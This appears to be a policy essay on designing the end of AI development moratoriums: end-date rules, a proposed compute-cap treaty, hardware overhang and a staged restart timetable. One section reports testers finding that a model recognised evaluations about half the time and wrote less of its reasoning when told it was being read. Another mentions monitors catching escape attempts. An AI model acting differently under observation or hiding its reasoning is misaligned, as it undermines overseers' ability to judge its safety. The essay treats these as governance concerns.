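| Date combined with a condition | Legislators set the date and someone else judges the condition | Depends on which takes precedence | The judge comes under heavy pressure as the date approaches |

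Sanders and Casar's bill would end its moratorium when a regulator opens. The Swiss moratorium began with a fixed end date, which Parliament has since moved several times. NIH lifted its funding pause in 2017, after an inquiry was completed.

### Combining a date with a condition

A moratorium can combine an end date with a condition in several ways. Suppose one is planned to end in month 12 and has a safety condition that researchers may or may not meet.

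| Rule | Condition met in month 9 | Condition met in month 15 | Condition never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt ends at whichever comes first | Ends in month 9 | Ends in month 12 | Ends in month 12 |
| The halt ends only when both the date and the condition are satisfied | Ends in month 12 | Ends in month 15 | Never ends |
| The halt ends on the date, with one extension of up to six months if the condition is unmet | Ends in month 12 | Ends in month 15 | Ends in month 18 |

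If a moratorium ends on a fixed date, a company that dislikes the safety condition can wait until then. A moratorium that lasts until the condition is met becomes a ban if the condition is impossible. A fixed date with one limited extension gives researchers more time if they need it and lets everyone know the latest possible end, but development may still resume before the condition is met.

Anthropic's current delay follows the second rule, with January as the date and the company's own satisfaction as the condition. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. According to the post, the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", five weeks before Amodei's essay. A company under commercial pressure is unlikely to make such a delay permanent, so the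 greater danger is that it will declare itself satisfied too soon.

### Who gains from a missed deadline

If development resumes by default, companies benefit from every delay in the decision and can cause some delays by handing over evidence late. If the halt continues by default, people who want it to be permanent benefit from delay.

The effect of a mandatory review can depend heavily on what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a US proposal that would require developers to submit new models to CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staffing, and a government could weaken it by cutting the centre's budget. If developers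 instead had to wait for CAISI to finish, a staff shortage would hold up even safe models.

One remedy is to make any extension depend on who caused the delay. If a company withheld test results for six weeks, its halt would last six weeks longer, while its competitors could resume on time. If the regulator was late, the halt could continue for a short fixed period and then end.

A company should also not be able to change the conditions for ending a pause during the pause. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's safety framework sets out four steps for a pause, one of which is updating the framework itself. An update could sensibly reflect what the company has learned from a new danger, but it could also let the company change the conditions it has to meet.

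### When a test gives no clear answer

A safety test can be inconclusive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra recognised that it was being tested. It also wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

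OpenAI treated the doubt as permission to proceed. A moratorium that did the same could end early because a model was good at recognising tests. But if doubt always prolonged the halt, it might never end, because models are likely to get better at recognising tests. A drafter could instead extend the halt once after an inconclusive result, then allow only a small increase in training. Nobody would have proved that the increase was safe, but researchers could study a slightly stronger model before anyone built a much stronger one.

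### Finke's proposal for a treaty

Researchers have written much more about how to start an international halt than about how to end one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms control and environmental treaties and finds none that specifies a result that would end the whole agreement. Most set a fixed term or let individual countries leave.

Finke imagines a treaty that caps training compute, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. He separates relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement, and expects a series of gradual increases. His recommendation depends on several assumptions about the countries involved:

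- the NATO members and China sign, but some countries with much weaker AI industries stay outside;
- the United States is about seven months ahead of China;
- no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations;
- members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect it to raise economic growth substantially.

The assumption about fear is the most doubtful. Finke supports it with a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures in both countries, but their views are not those of their governments. He replies that governments willing to negotiate a limit would probably share the concern. That is reasonable, but it means his design applies only after the hardest political problem has been solved.

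He grades seven kinds of exit on four criteria. He ranks accuracy highest, meaning that the condition tracks the real danger even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. Next is how much freedom the members keep, then verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition holds. Last is whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

| Kind of exit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Members' freedom | Precedent |
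|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One global AI project replaces the competing ones | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

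The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks generous, since Finke himself says it is far from clear that a period without incidents under the cap would show that stronger models are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately. A global project would remove the competitive pressure, but any country whose participation the treaty required could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

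Progress in preparedness is the only exit he rates high on accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and what counts as progress depends on which danger the members want to reduce.

**Loss of control.** Members could require a mathematical proof that a useful class of AI systems meets certain safety rules. Many developers treat such proofs as unattainable. Members could instead require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain in terms of the concepts it uses internally. Many researchers are working towards this but have not agreed on a precise test.

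To guard against deliberate misuse, members could require that paid testers fail to get harmful answers from a capable model within a fixed time. In one trial Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A system can therefore pass this kind of test and still fail when many more people attack it.

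A moratorium could end on the condition that each government submits a plan for dealing with job losses and international instability. This condition is easy to check, but meeting it would show only that the plans exist.

A council of experts could judge progress on all of these dangers, but Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He does not choose among the tests. He proposes that the cap last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions must address all three dangers, and the members must accept them. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed themselves mainly to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster, Finke would apply the limits immediately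 and set the conditions for relaxing them later.

If the members cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. An extension apparently needs everyone's consent. A country that wants the cap gone could then refuse every proposed condition and the extension. NATO has 32 members, so with China, 33 countries could do this. Finke suggests that a smaller group's agreement could be enough, which would help a great deal if the treaty named the group at the start.

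A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that was the shortest time in which anyone had built a frontier data centre. If every capable country signed, he would leave out this withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The comparison is odd, since any member of that treaty could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did.

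Five years is also a long time to keep the same compute cap. Finke acknowledges that better data and methods would keep improving AI under it. If methods made compute three times as effective each year, a training run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to one using 243 times as much compute at the start. In Gan's main scenario, adequate monitoring would also become too expensive long before then. A five-year treaty would need a falling cap and probably a limit on new chips.

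### Overhang

A long halt can also make the restart more dangerous, because chips and methods accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. This accumulation is called overhang. If the performance of available computing clusters grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the first large training run after a halt of t years can be 2.5^t times as large as the last one before it.

| Length of halt | Larger clusters only | With methods also improving threefold a year | Half-yearly models skipped |
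|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 0 |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 1 |
| 2 years | 6.25 times | 56 times | 3 |
| 3 years | 16 times | 420 times | 5 |

The last column is based on a developer that normally trains a new flagship model every six months. The first run after a two-year halt is no larger than the one the developer would have started on that date anyway, but nobody has built and studied the three models in between. An ability that would have appeared gradually could therefore appear all at once. Two years of safety work may make up for this, but only if its results carry over to a much larger model.

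The AI Futures Project compares unused compute to "dry tinder" because it could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement dissolves. In *AI 2040*, the group therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would lose their chips. It worries less about a halt in one country, which it thinks could last about a year at most.

Chips build up during a pause, and the AI Futures Project notes that companies could also generate training data for later and that people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A fixed end date encourages such preparation. Finke warns that developers who are confident a limit will expire can spend its last months getting ready to expand.

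#### Less investment

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a pause would also reduce research, investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field. A sharp jump is likely only if the pause holds back one input while all the others keep growing. A critic in the discussion estimated that a three-year pause would produce a 32,000-fold jump. That requires the combined effect of chips and methods to grow about 32-fold a year, far faster than in the table. The reply was that chipmakers had invested cautiously even during a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers suddenly bought less.

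Slower investment during a halt could make the jump in computing power at its end much smaller. If clusters grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.5, they would be 2.25 times as large after two years instead of 6.25 times. But investment responds slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a major upgrade of a chip factory at about two years, and describes very large data centres that take two to five years. Most of the chips delivered during a six-month halt would therefore come from factories already running and go into buildings already under construction. A halt of several years would affect investment much more, unless investors were sure it would end on time.

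A pause's effect on investment also depends on how much it covers. If it stops only the largest pretraining runs, companies can still earn money from existing models and improve their methods. New firms may also enter, since the leaders are easier to catch while they are paused. The counterargument that a pause lowers investment is therefore strongest for a broad halt and weakest for the narrow kind that governments could check most easily.

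#### Chips that serve customers

Companies could also use the freed chips to serve customers, and there may be enough demand. But Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported in June that the rental price of some compute was falling while demand for AI was still growing. Millions of extra chips on the market would probably lower prices further and lead companies to order fewer new ones.

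This would keep the chips in use but do little about the overhang, because a company could move them back to training on the day the halt ended. The reply works only if something slows the return to training, such as the slower cables between chips that Scher and colleagues propose.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a more drastic version in October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips designed to run approved ones. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would then phase out the older chips so nobody could use them in a renewed race. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, a member of the group, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a pause might last about ten years.

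With few training chips left, there would be little hardware overhang. Ending the pause early would also be very difficult, because factories would have to start making training chips again. That suits people who want a decade-long stop and fear that politicians will give in to pressure, but it suits a moratorium meant to end when research succeeds poorly, because the research might succeed years before new chips were available.

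### Lifting the limits in stages

The most practical answer to overhang is to have developers work through the intermediate model sizes they skipped during the halt. When the halt ends, a regulator could allow training runs up to 1.6 times as large as the largest run before the halt, which is six months of normal growth. The limit would then rise by the same factor every three months if the new models passed outside tests.

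After a one-year halt, clusters could support a training run 2.5 times the old size, but the first limit would be 1.6 times. Three months later, the limit would be 2.5 times and clusters could support 3.1 times. Six months after the halt ended, both figures would be about 4 times, and the limit would no longer restrict anyone. After a two-year halt, catching up would take 18 months. A six-month halt would need no staged limits, because the first run would be only one ordinary step larger than the old size.

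Three months is a tight schedule for training and testing a large model. If each stage took six months, the limit would rise only as fast as the clusters grew and never catch up with them. The staged restart would then become permanent pacing, even though no one had voted for that.

A limit on the size of runs also fails to cover better methods and later training. Instead, a regulator could limit the share of compute that goes to capability research. In Gan's study of pauses, a company that resumes with more chips can return to its original pace by using a smaller share of them. If clusters grew 2.5-fold each year, a company that had used half its compute for capability research would use 20% after a one-year halt and 8% after a two-year halt. Progress would resume at its old speed, apart from any gain from better methods. But inspectors would have to know what every group of chips was doing,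 which is much harder than measuring one large run.

In Gan's model, what the halt achieves also depends on how the company restarts. In his main scenario, a year devoted entirely to safety research falls just short of keeping the later danger below his limit if the company then returns to its usual safety effort, but it is enough if the company also puts its spare compute into safety research during the restart. The AI Futures Project's proposals could lead to such a restart in steps, from a full pause to minimum shares for safety research that the government would adjust as it measured the models' capabilities.

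### An illustrative twelve-month timetable

The following illustrative timetable assumes a US law that stops the largest pretraining runs and later training that makes the biggest models more capable. The law would let companies keep selling and repairing existing products.

| Month | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Legislators appoint a research board, publish the questions and pass marks, and have officials recruit a citizens' panel | A law that leaves time to prepare |
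| 1 | The board commissions studies, and companies give researchers models and compute | Contracts and secure computers |
| 2–5 | Researchers run the experiments | Access granted in month 1 |
| 6 | The board publishes interim results and drops studies that cannot finish in time | Usable data from most studies |
| 7–8 | Outside teams repeat the most important experiments, and the board publishes its final report | Interim results that show what to repeat |
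| 9–10 | The panel deliberates, and anyone may send written comments | The final report |
| 11 | The regulator decides and publishes its reasons | The report and the panel's recommendations |
| 12 | Companies register their planned runs and inspectors prepare, or the regulator announces an extension | The decision |
| 13 onwards | The staged restart begins, or the halt continues for up to six months | Test capacity for each stage |

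Legislators would set the pass marks before anyone knew the results. For example, a monitoring system might have to catch nearly every escape attempt in a set its developers had never seen. If the methods passed and the panel accepted the remaining risk, the restart would begin. If the methods failed, if the results were unclear, or if the panel objected, the regulator could extend the halt once. The halt would end in month 18 regardless, but the limit would stay at its first stage, 1.6 times the old size, until a developer passed.

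This default avoids both an unconditional restart and a complete ban. It also lets the regulator keep a low limit in place for years. Legislators would have to set a date for voting on the limit itself.

The timetable leaves no room for delay. If companies take two extra months to provide access, the final report slips from the end of month 8 to the end of month 10. The panel then deliberates in months 11 and 12, and the regulator can't decide until month 13, after the halt was due to end. To keep the original date, the board would have to skip the repeat experiments, or the panel would have to deliberate without the final results, as the British public did in 2003. Extending the halt by the length of the delay for the companies that caused it would remove much of the incentive to cause one.

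Recruiting the panel late does less damage than starting the experiments late. If recruitment takes a month too long, the research continues as planned, and only the decision and restart preparations are delayed. Officials can prevent this by recruiting the panel before the halt begins, although the experiments cannot start that early.

Interim results take time to produce, but they can also save time later. If they show in month 6 that safety methods are improving much more slowly than hoped, the regulator can warn companies of an extension half a year in advance. It can also tell legislators that six more months will probably not be enough, so they can consider a new law before the old one expires.

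An extension also delays the end of the restart by more than the length of the extension. If the moratorium lasted until month 18 instead of month 12, the clusters would allow a run about 4 times the old size instead of 2.5. The staged restart would take twelve months instead of six, so the limit would stop holding companies back in month 30 instead of month 18.

The extension could also outlast the US lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. A twelve-month halt by the United States alone would use up roughly all of that time, and the staged restart would add further delay. The law would need an emergency exit in case a foreign developer was about to overtake US developers. It would have to name the official who could invoke the exit and require the evidence for that decision to be published. An eighteen-month halt would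 be hard to sustain unless China had joined it by then.
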